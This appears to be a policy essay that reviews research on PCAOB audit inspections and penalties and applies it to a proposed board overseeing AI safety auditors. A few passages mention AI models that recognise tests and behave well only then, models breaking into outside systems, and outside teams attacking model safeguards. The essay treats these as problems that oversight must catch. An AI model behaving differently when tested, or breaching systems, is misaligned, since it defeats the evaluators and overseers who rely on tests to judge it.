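Counts are better than percentages while the numbers are small, because "three of ten" shows how few audits there were. If the board later has too many audits to inspect them all, it should report results for randomly selected audits separately from those for audits it chose for risk, with the number of files in each group. Even while it inspects every audit, it could choose some of the parts it reads at random and report those results separately. Auditors could not prepare for the random selections,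 so these results would give the fairest picture of their ordinary work.

The board could settle an argument like the one over the PCAOB's 2025 rates by having inspectors re-grade old files. Each year it would mix a few of these with the new files, remove the dates and earlier verdicts where possible, and give them to inspectors who had not seen them. If inspectors passed files that their predecessors had failed, inspections had become more lenient. If they reached the same verdicts on the old files and found fewer faults in the new ones, the audits had probably improved. The age of AI files would be hard to hide because the model version reveals the year, but even an imperfect test would be better evidence than the trend in deficiency rates alone.

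Publishing more about each audit makes it harder to hide whose audit it was. The PCAOB can keep a bank anonymous by calling it "Issuer A" because thousands of companies are listed in the United States. There are only about five frontier developers, so a reader who learned that a model was good at breaking into networks and came out in March could quickly identify the company. The law should therefore let the board name the developer and the auditor, and withhold only details that would help an attacker or reveal a genuine trade secret.

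## Whether inspection improves audits

A deficiency rate, even if measured perfectly, could not show whether inspection improves audits, because nobody can observe how the same auditors would have worked without inspection. Economists have therefore studied places and periods in which the PCAOB could inspect some auditors but not others. Most of these studies find that inspection helps, though the evidence that it makes auditors work harder is stronger than the evidence that it makes companies' accounts more accurate.

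### Public signs of a good audit

Researchers can rarely read engagement files, so they use public signs of quality instead:

- A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published. In a "Big R" restatement, the error is so serious that the company tells investors to stop relying on the old accounts.
- A going-concern warning is an auditor's statement that the company may not survive the coming year.
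- A reported control weakness is a gap in the company's internal controls that could let a material error into the accounts.
- Earnings management is the use of accounting choices to improve the reported profit. Researchers look for unusually large gaps between profit and cash received, and for profits just above zero.
- The earnings response is how far the share price moves when a company reports an unexpectedly high or low profit. A larger movement suggests that investors trust the figures.

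All of these depend on the company as well as the auditor.

Daniel Aobdia, an accounting professor who worked at the PCAOB for two years, had access to its confidential records. His paper *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compares several such measures with inspectors' verdicts on 3,997 audits from 2003 to 2012. The inspectors had found 27 per cent of these audits deficient. A deficiency was 11 percentage points more likely if the company had restated its accounts, and 7 points more likely if it had reported a profit just above zero.

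Audits with going-concern warnings were more likely to be deficient, even though many researchers count a warning as a sign of a tough auditor. One explanation is that an auditor who has warned investors has less to fear from a lawsuit and so does less work. Failing companies may also keep such poor records that they are hard to audit.

Together, the public signs explained only 6 to 15 per cent of the variation in which audits were deficient. Inspectors read only parts of each file, so the signs may be somewhat better than this range suggests. Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* later tested fifteen academic measures against both PCAOB inspections and audit firms' internal inspections. Three, including restatements, agreed with both. A study that relies on a single sign therefore deserves some suspicion, especially if that sign is going-concern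 warnings.

### Auditors the inspectors could not reach

The PCAOB began inspecting American auditors while the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was also taking effect, so a simple comparison of audits before and after cannot separate the two. Foreign auditors offer a better test. Some governments, including China's until 2022, kept the inspectors out, while auditors elsewhere had to let them in. A researcher can then calculate

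effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

where *A* is the average quality of audits by firms the PCAOB could inspect, *B* is the average for firms it could not, and 0 and 1 stand for the years before and after inspections began. Anything that changed for both groups, such as a recession, cancels out.

In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it could not, all with foreign clients that report to the SEC. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors that the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and reported more control weaknesses, and their clients managed earnings less. The pattern held in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

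Aobdia's results weaken the evidence from going-concern warnings, but the other two signs support the same conclusion. A harder problem is that governments did not refuse access at random. A country that kept American inspectors out may have differed in other ways that affected its auditors over the same years, and the formula cannot remove a change that happened in only one group.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied the same kind of auditor's work for clients not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. The PCAOB does not inspect those audits, yet their quality improved after the auditor's first inspection, and by more than it had under the threat of inspection alone. This suggests that some firms changed how they worked in general, rather than improving only the audits that inspectors were likely to review.

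*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares US companies already covered by the new regime with those not yet covered. The regime reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who their auditor was and when inspectors first visited that auditor. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once a company's auditor came under oversight. The staggered dates make it much less likely that some other event caused the change. But the study measures investors' trust, which might have risen simply because investors knew that auditors were being checked, even if audits had not improved.

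Greater trust in auditors can still help their clients raise money and invest. In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, Shroff (2019) found that when a foreign auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside finance worth 1.4 per cent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 per cent of assets. The effects were larger for companies that were short of money and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. Accounting Today's *Study supports PCAOB oversight in boosting investor confidence* reported smaller estimates for the effect of additional oversight, 0.5 and 0.3 per cent, from an earlier version of the paper. The two versions may not measure exactly the same effect, but the gap is a reason to treat the 1.4 per cent as a rough figure.

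### What auditors do after an inspection

Aobdia also followed individual audits after inspection. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), he used inspection records from 2003 to 2013 and, for the eight largest firms, each team's hours from 2008 onwards. After inspectors found a deficiency, the team spent 9 per cent more hours on that client the following year than teams on uninspected audits did, and partners spent 20 per cent more. Two years later the client had fewer restatements. The gains were largest where inspectors had also criticised the firm's quality control system. Teams also spent more hours on uninspected audits that shared an office or a partner with a deficient one.

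*The impact of the PCAOB individual engagement inspection process* (2018) found that when an audit passed inspection, its quality fell the next year and its hours fell the year after that. A team that has just passed knows that inspectors are less likely to return to the same client soon, and it may conclude that it has been doing more work than it needs to. The study describes firms and clients as gravitating towards the level at which inspectors record a deficiency. Firms that specialised in the client's industry did not relax, probably because their clients expected better work.

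These effects are more closely balanced than they first appear. The PCAOB inspected about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms, and 72 per cent of all inspected audits passed. At those rates, one of these firms would improve 14 audits after failed inspections and relax on 36 after passed ones. The net effect depends heavily on how far the improvements spread to the firm's other 950 audits. Aobdia thinks it is positive, and suggests more random inspections so that a team that has just passed cannot assume it will avoid another inspection.

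Some of both changes might have happened without the inspectors. An audit that was unusually short of staff one year is more likely to be deficient, and its hours would tend to recover the next year anyway. An unusually careful audit is more likely to pass, and the next year's audit would tend to be less careful. Comparing inspected audits with uninspected ones does not fully remove this problem.

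Between 2005 and 2009, auditors issued fewer and fewer adverse opinions on companies' internal controls, while more of the companies with clean opinions turned out to have misstated their accounts. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine this work more closely. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compares audit firms with one another and over time. It finds that when inspectors identified more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions.

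Auditors also gave more adverse opinions to companies whose accounts were wrong at the time, and which therefore deserved them. This makes the study more convincing than one that only counts warnings, which auditors could issue merely to protect themselves. Audit fees rose, so clients paid for at least part of the improvement.

Auditors have been more sceptical. In interviews that DeFond and Lennox summarise, they said most deficiencies reflected differences in professional judgement, and that inspectors had neither the incentives nor the expertise to find what mattered. The PCAOB replies that it records a deficiency only where evidence is missing. Auditors have also long complained that they spend the extra hours on documentation for inspectors. Aobdia doubts this because partners' hours rose so much, and firms would normally leave paperwork to junior staff. That is a fair point, but a partner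 whose career depends on the next inspection might well check the paperwork personally.

Research on audit firms' own internal inspections gives the complaint more support. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams could often predict which audits would be inspected and concentrated their effort on those. The extra effort raised their chances of a good rating, and there was some evidence that the client's accounts improved that year. An earlier version, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, found that the accounts improved only where the firm's inspection programme was effective. Elsewhere the extra work was probably just excessive documentation. Inspection can therefore improve audits or merely add paperwork, depending on what the inspector rewards.

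### Auditors that left the market

Inspection might also raise quality by driving out poor auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those that left had more often avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules than those that stayed, and had received worse peer review and inspection reports. Their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from their next auditor.

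Fargher, Jiang and Yu tested the same idea in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, but measured audit quality by restatements and earnings management. They found instead that the auditors that left were no worse than the small firms that replaced them. Restatements are the better measure, given what Aobdia found about going-concern warnings. The first study's other measures also partly reflect how willing a firm was to deal with regulators, and a small firm that audited well but disliked paperwork would have had good reason to leave. The evidence that the worst auditors left first is therefore weak, although many small ones clearly left.

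### Whether clients use the reports

If companies preferred auditors with good inspection reports, poor auditors would lose business even if the board imposed no penalty. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found no sign of this in the PCAOB's early years. They counted the weaknesses in 545 inspection reports, 250 of which had none, and predicted each firm's number from its size and peer review record. Firms did not lose market share when they had more weaknesses than predicted, or gain it when they had fewer.

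Despite their faults, the old peer reviews influenced clients, and firms gained business after a clean review and lost it after an unfavourable one. Lennox and Pittman attribute the difference from PCAOB inspections to two things that peer reviewers published and the PCAOB does not: serious weaknesses in quality control, and an overall verdict on the firm. They conclude that the public knew less about audit firms under the new system. But their data also provide a good argument for the change, because firms that received an unfavourable review were more likely to choose a different reviewer next time, which no firm can do with the PCAOB.

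PCAOB inspection reports contain some useful information. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that clients of small auditors whose reports identified serious deficiencies were more likely to restate their accounts. For the large firms inspected every year, the results conflicted, and the reports did not seem to distinguish better auditors from worse ones.

Clients appear to care more about their own audit than about the firm's general record. Kellogg Insight reports that clients of the bigger firms were more likely to change auditor after inspectors found a deficiency in their own audit. The client usually hears about the deficiency from the auditor. Sometimes the auditor ended the relationship because the client had been withholding information. Neither happened at smaller firms, and Aobdia speculates that some of their clients may prefer an auditor who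 asks few questions.

### The argument over restatements

In the most recent research, *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) question whether inspectors' findings are the right standard for audit quality. They argue that an audit exists to tell readers whether the accounts are materially wrong, so its quality is how accurately and reliably it does that. They asked 17 audit committee members to make 12 choices each between two audit teams. A team's past accuracy influenced the choice more than its inspection record, experience or quality controls, and how well the team communicated mattered almost as much as accuracy. Of another 20 committee members they interviewed, 19 thought audit quality in the market was strong.

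American audits look good by this standard. Doxey and colleagues find that serious restatements have been rare since 2007, and that the losses in share value around them cost investors about $25 a year for every $100,000 invested in the market. NACD, an association of company directors, published similar figures from the Center for Audit Quality. The PCAOB inspected 4,668 audits at the largest firms between 2009 and 2022 and found 31 per cent deficient, but only 37 led to a serious ("Big R") restatement.

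Doxey and colleagues address the objection that an auditor who does no work and signs a clean opinion will usually be right. They answer that such an auditor would eventually miss a real error, and that over thousands of audits these misses show up as restatements. But a restatement requires someone to discover the error and the company to admit it, so restatements miss any error that stays hidden. PCAOB (2025) puts the rate of Big R restatements at about 3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2024, below the 5 per cent that Doxey and colleagues use as the usual limit of acceptable risk. If only half of all serious errors came to light, the true rate would be about 6 per cent, which is above that limit.

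The PCAOB's figures also suggest that changing auditors exposes errors. Just under 30 per cent of these restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, although only 11 per cent of companies change auditor in a typical year. A new auditor has no earlier opinion of its own to defend, but part of the difference may be because troubled companies change auditors more often.

Inspectors do not redo the audit, so NACD goes too far in saying that inspections confirmed the auditors' opinions 99 per cent of the time. Swanquist, one of the 2025 study's four authors, holds a professorship named after Ernst & Young, though that does not refute the argument. The PCAOB's own board was divided over whether restatements are a good measure of audit quality. In 2024 Christina Ho, then a member, said the falling number of restatements suggested "a more positive and hopeful reality" than the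 deficiency rate, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*. Erica Williams, the chair, rejected them as a measure.

Restatements are rare, which limits how much benefit from inspection researchers can show. If only a few companies in a hundred have a serious error each year, better audits can lower that number only slightly. Researchers also cannot tell from a study of thousands of ordinary companies whether inspectors have prevented another fraud on the scale of Enron's.

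### The balance of the evidence

DeFond and Lennox wrote in 2017 that researchers had generally found little evidence that inspections improved American audits. Opinion has since shifted. In *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, Hanlon and Shroff judge that the weight of the evidence shows better audits and economic benefits for the clients of inspected auditors. Shroff also wrote one of the favourable studies, but their conclusion is reasonable because studies with different designs find effects in the same direction. The results from the foreign comparisons and from DeFond and Lennox's study of internal-control audits would also be hard to explain if inspection achieved nothing.

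The studies best support the claim that auditors who fail an inspection do more work and report more of the problems they find. They give moderate support to the claim that accounts become more accurate. They do not establish that the benefits exceed the higher fees, or that publishing the results creates market pressure on auditors to improve. Most of the evidence comes from the PCAOB's first decade, when inspection was new, and later inspections may bring much smaller gains.

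### What would count as a restatement in AI

A board for AI auditors would need a measure of audit quality that does not come from its own inspectors. Otherwise it could report fewer deficiencies every year even if the audits did not improve.

The closest equivalent to a restatement is an incident that the audit should have prevented. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's controls stop its model from reaching outside systems, and three months later the model breaks into one. The auditor cannot dismiss the break-in as a dispute over paperwork. But a restatement corrects the accounts the auditor approved, whereas the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards several times since the audit. Investigators would have to establish that the fault existed at the time of the audit and was within its scope.

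Serious incidents may also be too rare to show whether inspection improves audits. If 2 per cent of audits were followed by a serious incident within a year and inspection halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 25 audits a year, collecting that many would take more than 180 years. The board should investigate each incident, because it is very good evidence about one audit, but it cannot use the total to judge its own work. Lesser incidents are more common, but the count would depend on how honestly developers reported them.

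Failed re-performance can be measured much sooner. A team can repeat tests from every audit, including those in which nothing has gone wrong, and count how often the results hold. But a model that recognises a test may behave well both times, so a falling failure rate would show that auditors had become more careful, but not that their conclusions about the model were true. The measure would also become less useful if inspectors used the same tests, because auditors would learn to make those results repeatable.

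Checking whether anybody breaks a safeguard soon after a clean report tests the auditor's conclusion more directly. Outsiders attack new models constantly, so evidence accumulates quickly, and they have no interest in protecting the auditor. However, the number of breaks depends on how many people try, so the auditor of an obscure model would look better than the auditor of a popular one, which will attract thousands of attackers. A break that uses an attack nobody had thought of at the time of the audit is also little evidence of how careful the auditor was.

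The board could correct for both problems by paying an independent team to spend the same number of hours, say 100, attacking each model within a month of its audit report. The team would attack the version the auditor examined and separately record any breaks that used methods published before the audit ended. If the team broke a safeguard in an afternoon with a six-month-old method, the auditor probably missed something. The board would still need to compare the result with the audit report, because the auditor may have correctly warned that the safeguard was weak.

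Counting the warnings in audit reports would be a misleading way to measure whether inspection improves audits, because an auditor can add warnings instead of doing the work. It would repeat the mistake made with going-concern warnings. Hours and fees reflect effort, but they rise just as much when that effort goes into documentation.

### Introducing inspection so that its effect can be measured

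The PCAOB did not set out to measure its own effect, so researchers have had to rely on chance differences created by financial year-ends and foreign politics. A new board could plan the comparison in advance. In the first year, before inspections began, an outside team would repeat tests and attack safeguards for every compulsory audit to provide a baseline. The board would then randomly choose half of the auditors for inspection in the second year and inspect the rest in the third. If it instead started with the auditors it trusted least, it would run into the same difficulty as the PCAOB's risk-based selection.

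Suppose the outside team finds in the first year that 30 per cent of the tested claims fail in both groups. In the second year, 15 per cent fail among the inspected auditors and 25 per cent among those still waiting. Everybody improved, perhaps because test methods did, but the inspected auditors improved by 10 points more:

(15 − 30) − (25 − 30) = −10

With a dozen auditors, this result might still be due to chance. If each did two audits a year and the team tested ten claims in each, there would be 120 claims in each group. But claims from one auditor tend to fail together because the same people and software produced them. With *m* claims per auditor and a correlation *ρ* between them, *n* claims carry only as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For *m* = 20 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 120 claims are equivalent to about 41 independent ones. A simple comparison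 of the two groups in the second year could then reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in the failure rate from 30 per cent to 7 per cent. Using each auditor's first-year results would help somewhat.

The board could still study the effects of inspection once every auditor was subject to it. Each year it could randomly assign audits to a full or brief inspection, telling the auditors only after they had issued their reports. The outside team would then compare the same auditors' next audits of the same developers. This would test whether AI auditors relax after a good result, as accountants apparently do, and random assignment would avoid the distortion that comes from choosing risky files. The board could also follow Fung and colleagues by looking at voluntary tests that the same auditors do outside its authority. If those improved too, the auditors would have changed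 their habits.

Telling auditors in advance which parts of their work inspectors will read would make the comparison overstate the effect of inspection, because auditors could move their best people to those parts without improving the audit as a whole. If the board published detailed inspection reports during the second year, auditors still waiting to be inspected could learn from them, and the comparison would then understate the effect.

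Leaving half of the auditors uninspected for a year is risky, particularly since a board with only 20 or 30 audits to cover could inspect every file from the start. The outside team would reduce the risk because it tests every audited model, whichever group the auditor is in. If the team found a dangerous result, it would have to tell the developer and the government at once. The auditor would soon hear of it, so the waiting group would no longer be completely untouched, and the board would have to accept a less clear comparison. The board could also shorten the wait to six months, but it would then have fewer audits to compare.

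## Investigations and penalties

A Part I.A finding carries no penalty. If an auditor has lied, or has done bad work repeatedly, the PCAOB can bring a disciplinary case that may end in a fine or the loss of the right to audit listed companies. It has brought far fewer such cases since its leadership changed in 2025. A board for AI auditors could leave developers with nobody to audit them if it imposed its heaviest penalty, a ban on auditing.

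### How a case proceeds

A case may start with an inspector's referral, a whistleblower's tip or a company's public filings. The PCAOB's *Section 5. Investigations and Adjudications* lets the enforcement director open an informal inquiry into a possible violation. The board can then order a formal investigation, in which staff demand documents and take sworn testimony.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors must cooperate with PCAOB investigations, and the PCAOB can revoke a firm's registration just for refusing to testify or produce its files. The firm's clients have no such duty. The PCAOB can ask a client for documents, but if the client declines, it needs the SEC to issue a subpoena. That would be a serious gap in AI cases, because much of the evidence, such as the developer's logs of what the auditor asked for, is on the developer's computers. A board for AI auditors should be able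 to subpoena developers itself.

If the board brings charges, a hearing officer decides the case first. According to the PCAOB, this officer is a lawyer it employs who works independently of the enforcement staff. The auditor usually has 20 days to answer the charges, or five if the only charge is refusing to cooperate. An auditor who does not answer can lose by default. The hearing resembles a trial, with witnesses and cross-examination, and the enforcement staff must prove their case. The losing side can ask for a review by the board and then by the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty. An auditor who loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court.

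Of the 37 cases that the PCAOB completed in 2025, 36 ended in settlements, which an auditor can propose at any stage. Auditors who contest their cases have begun to challenge the process itself. *John Doe v. PCAOB Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by the civil liberties group NCLA, argues that the board's hearings unconstitutionally deny accountants a jury trial.

### Why the public hears last

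The Act closes hearings to the public unless the board finds good cause to open them and the parties consent. An appeal to the SEC automatically suspends the penalty, and the board may not publish a penalty while it is suspended, according to the PCAOB's *Enforcement Actions* page. An auditor who has lost before both the hearing officer and the board can therefore continue to sign audit reports for clients who do not know about the decision.

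Andersen's collapse is the best argument for this secrecy, because it shows that a public charge can destroy an audit firm even if the case against it later fails. Andersen's clients began to leave in large numbers when prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, three months before it was convicted. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

But secrecy also gives accused auditors an incentive to delay. Mondaq's *An Assessment of the PCAOB's Enforcement Program to Date Under Sarbanes-Oxley* notes that an accused auditor has little reason to agree to a public hearing and that appeals can take years. The PCAOB asked Congress to open its proceedings to the public, but Congress has not changed the law. In making the request, the PCAOB cited Gately & Associates, a small firm that issued 29 more audit reports while its case was still secret, according to Thomson Reuters' *Enforcement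 Staff Supports Legislation to Make PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Public*.

Years of secrecy would do more harm in AI than in financial auditing, because a developer could release several generations of models while relying on a discredited auditor's reports. A reasonable compromise would keep the investigation secret but publish the charges once the board files them. An appeal could suspend a fine, because paying it later harms nobody, but should not automatically suspend a ban on signing reports.

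### The penalties

The Act allows the board to impose:

- censure, which is a formal reprimand;
- extra training;
- limits on what a firm or person may do, such as a ban on accepting new clients;
- fines;
- a temporary or permanent bar on a person working for any registered firm;
- suspension or permanent revocation of a firm's registration;
- any other appropriate sanction under the board's rules, such as bringing in an outside consultant.

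The maximum fines apply to each violation, so the total fine in a case with several violations can exceed the maximum for one. The SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) sets the maximums as follows.

| Conduct | Individual | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | $174,109 | $3,482,201 |
| Intentional or reckless conduct, or repeated negligence | $1,305,824 | $26,116,495 |

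These limits normally rise every year. The SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026) left them unchanged because the government shutdown of late 2025 kept officials from collecting the price data.

Bars, revocations and limits on a firm's activities also require intentional or reckless conduct or repeated negligence, so a firm cannot lose its registration over one careless audit. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, which reviews 2025, found that the PCAOB ordered about 82 per cent of the firms it penalised over audits that year to take corrective steps. Eleven per cent lost their registration temporarily, for an average of 2.3 years, and 7 per cent lost it permanently. All the penalised firms paid a fine.

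### From record fines to almost no cases

| Year | Cases completed | Fines in cases about audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21 | $1.1 million |
| 2022 | 42 | $10.5 million |
| 2023 | 46 | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | 51 | $35.5 million |
| 2025 | 37 | $17.6 million |

Cornerstone Research compiled these figures. The case counts include late filings and refusals to cooperate, which bring in very little money. Erica Williams chaired the board from January 2022 to July 2025. *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (Forman and Karageorge, 2026) attributes three-quarters of all the fines in the board's history to her tenure. Her methods included sweeps, in which staff investigated many firms at once for the same violation. Sweeps produced more than a third of the cases from 2022 to 2024.

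Williams resigned on 22 July 2025 at the request of Paul Atkins, the new SEC chairman. Only five of that year's 33 audit cases came after she left, and they brought in less than 2 per cent of the year's fines. In December George Botic, the acting chair, replaced enforcement with openness about audits in his list of the three main ways the board protects investors. The board cut its enforcement budget for 2026 by 15 per cent. Its acting head of enforcement said staff would not pursue auditors who posed no significant risk to investors.

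Soyoung Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* that no new penalties appeared between 13 January and 21 July 2026. The July order, the first under Demetrios Logothetis, revoked the registration of Zhen Hui, a Hong Kong firm, and fined the firm and its managing partner $60,000 jointly. Zhen Hui had issued six audit reports without the second review that PCAOB standards require. In three audits, it had checked the client's sales only against invoices the client had written.

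Some of the gap arose because investigators left and the shutdown delayed the appointment of a new board. The SEC was also preparing to take over some of the work. Foley & Lardner's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reported that in March the SEC advertised for managers of a new "SOX Group", named after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, to investigate auditors. The law firm King & Spalding expected this group to replace much of the PCAOB's enforcement (*The SEC's New SOX Group*). But the SEC had brought only two cases against auditors in 2025.

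Logothetis has continued enforcement. He appointed a new director in June and divided the staff into five specialist units in November (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*). One unit will investigate failures connected with signs of fraud, and another will deal with the use of AI in company audits. Forman and Karageorge predicted in February that the number of cases would fall substantially in 2026 and that fines would fall even further, and the results for the first half of the year matched their prediction.

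### Cheating at KPMG Netherlands

The PCAOB imposed its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm in April 2024 for cheating on training tests. Between 2017 and 2022, hundreds of the firm's staff, including partners, had shared answers to compulsory tests on subjects such as auditing standards and professional ethics. During the investigation, the firm said it had known nothing about the cheating until a whistleblower reported it in 2022. That was untrue, since Marc Hogeboom, who ran the firm's audit business, had shared answers himself. The PCAOB fined him $150,000 and barred him permanently.

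KPMG had already had a warning in 2019, when its American firm paid the SEC $50 million over the stolen inspection lists and cheating in training tests. The Dutch fine was close to the 2024 maximum of about $25.5 million for a single violation. The false statements, which were much more serious than sharing test answers, help justify a fine that large. Inspectors depend on what auditors write in their files and say in interviews, and a firm that lies to investigators about its training may also lie about its audits.

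The case led the board to look at KPMG's competitors. In June 2025 the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and Ernst & Young agreed to pay a combined $8.5 million for similar cheating.

### The files at BF Borgers

BF Borgers was a small audit firm in Colorado with hundreds of listed clients, including Donald Trump's media company. On 3 May 2024 the SEC announced that the firm had failed to follow PCAOB standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Staff had copied the previous year's audit papers, changed the dates and presented them as new work. They had also recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm paid $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, paid $2 million. Both accepted an immediate and permanent ban on practising before the SEC.

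PCAOB inspectors had already found deficiencies in the firm's audits, but the firm kept signing reports and clients kept using them. More than three years passed between the first filings in the case and the ban. Inspectors can discover poor work fairly quickly, but after an inspection report a firm has a year to correct problems privately, and a disciplinary case requires a separate investigation. The SEC ended the matter with a single settlement that took effect the same day.

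The Zhen Hui case moved faster. In September 2025 the PCAOB published an inspection report in which every audit reviewed was deficient, and the penalty followed ten months later. Even ten months would cover most of a yearly audit cycle at an AI developer. A board for AI auditors could shorten the gap by letting inspectors who found invented or copied results bar the auditor from issuing reports for 30 days while the board checked its other files. A hearing officer would need to approve any extension, because a mistaken suspension could ruin a small organisation.

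Copied work is also easy to detect in an AI audit. Two long transcripts from separate tests should almost never match word for word, since a model's answers vary. A program could compare every new file with the auditor's old ones in minutes.

### Too lenient, or too concerned with paperwork

For most of its history, critics accused the PCAOB of punishing too little. It did not announce its first settled case against a firm until 2005. By 2013 it had issued 58 disciplinary orders, and its largest fine was $2 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *An Introduction to the PCAOB Enforcement Program*. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in 2019 that inspectors had found more than 800 seriously deficient audits at the four largest American firms. The board had brought 18 cases against those firms or their staff, with fines totaling $6.5 million.

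Most deficient audits do not deserve a penalty, since the auditor may have made an honest mistake. But the PCAOB's fines were too small to matter to the largest firms. Even today's maximum of $26 million is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of Deloitte's American firm.

Christina Ho, a board member until January 2026, makes the opposite complaint in an article for the Cato Institute. She writes that 27 per cent of the orders between January 2022 and March 2025 dealt with minor infractions, such as forms filed a few days late. She would move enforcement to the SEC, which she expects to focus on fraud and materially false accounts.

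Her figures weaken the argument that paperwork crowded out serious cases. The minor infractions brought in only 6 per cent of the fines, and a late form takes very little time to prove. Her complaint is stronger when applied to the size of fines. In 2025 the median fine for a firm was $500,000 if the case concerned only its quality control, and $60,000 if it concerned only its audits. Much of the difference is because the quality control cases included exam cheating at large firms, while small firms did many of the bad audits. Still, an investor might reasonably expect the fine for a bad audit to be larger than the fine for cheating on an exam.

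The two complaints are compatible, because a board can chase late forms and still let bad audits go unpunished. An AI board could penalize late forms with an automatic daily charge and reserve its investigators for false statements, invented results and conclusions the auditor had no evidence for.

### When there are too few auditors

More than 2,000 listed companies audited by Andersen had to find new auditors within months, and the five large firms became four. Regulators have been reluctant to lose another. In 2005 KPMG's American firm admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters that helped rich clients avoid billions of dollars in tax. Prosecutors charged the firm with conspiracy but, partly out of fear that a conviction would destroy it too, agreed to suspend the case in return for $456 million and an outside monitor. A judge dismissed the charge in 2007. The largest firms have therefore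 had good reason to believe that no American authority would close them.

BF Borgers had no such protection, because its clients were mostly small companies that many other firms could audit, though some had to pay to have old accounts re-audited. Revocation is a credible threat only when clients can hire another auditor, and a developer that needs an evaluator of biological risks may not be able to find one.

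Staff can move to other firms, which makes this problem a little smaller. Whole offices of Andersen joined its competitors and took their clients with them. If a board closed one of two biological evaluators, the other might hire its honest staff within weeks. But AI companies want the same people and can usually pay more, so some would probably stop auditing.

Because auditors are scarce, a developer that disliked a strict one could also report it for a minor breach and hope for a suspension, an opportunity that listed companies seldom have. The board should accept complaints from developers, since they see the whole audit, but should check whether a complaint arrived just after an unfavourable draft report.

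### Penalties short of closure

Four lesser remedies would let a board punish an auditor without removing it from the market.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main weakness in a small field |
|---|---|---|
| Bar one lead auditor | Punishes the person who made the decision | The organisation may blame one person for a common practice |
| Install a monitor | Stops the same fault from recurring | Most qualified monitors work for competitors or developers |
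| Order a new audit at the auditor's expense | Tells the public whether the conclusion was right | Needs a second team with the same skills and access |
| Ban new clients | Costs the auditor future income | Hardly matters if the auditor already works for most developers |

Barring individuals would address the weakness that Enron exposed, when partners in Houston put one client ahead of their firm's reputation. The bar would need to cover jobs at AI developers as well as auditing work. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a barred accountant may not take an accounting or financial management job at a listed company without permission from the PCAOB or the SEC. Without a similar rule, a barred AI auditor could join the developer whose model they had approved, perhaps for a higher salary.

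Regulators have banned large accounting firms from taking new clients. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from accepting new listed clients in the United States for six months because it had a business partnership with a company it audited. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator imposed a similar two-year ban on the firm's German branch after the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company that had reported €1.9 billion it did not have. The ban was a heavier penalty than the accompanying €500,000 fine. An AI auditor that already had three of the five frontier developers as clients would lose much less from such a ban, because it could gain only two more. The board could instead forbid it to renew one of its contracts, provided that another auditor could take over.

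The most useful remedy is the new audit, because it protects people who rely on the report as well as punishing the auditor. Suppose the auditor that dropped 14 successful break-ins at a developer's request did the same in two other audits. The board could order a second team to repeat the affected tests within a month and publish the results. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a complete audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and repeating a few tests should cost much less. If no second team existed, the board's inspectors would have to do the work.

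A monitor could then approve every excluded test for a year. The board would bar the lead tester only if the tester knew that the developer's explanation was doubtful. It would reserve revocation for an auditor that falsified results or lied to investigators, because no monitor can make such an auditor's files trustworthy. The law should allow the milder remedies after a single negligent audit. The PCAOB has to prove recklessness or repeated negligence before it can ban new clients, and a board that oversees 20 audits a year might wait a long time for an auditor to repeat its negligence.

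### Fines for a small nonprofit

The PCAOB's ordinary maximum fine of $3.5 million is trivial for a global accounting firm, but it would force a ten-person evaluator with a yearly budget of $3 million to close. Even METR, with $71 million in commitments, would lose more than a third of it to the highest fine. Donors would in effect pay the fine, and the work they had funded would stop. A nonprofit also has no shareholders to demand better management after a fine, though donors may do so.

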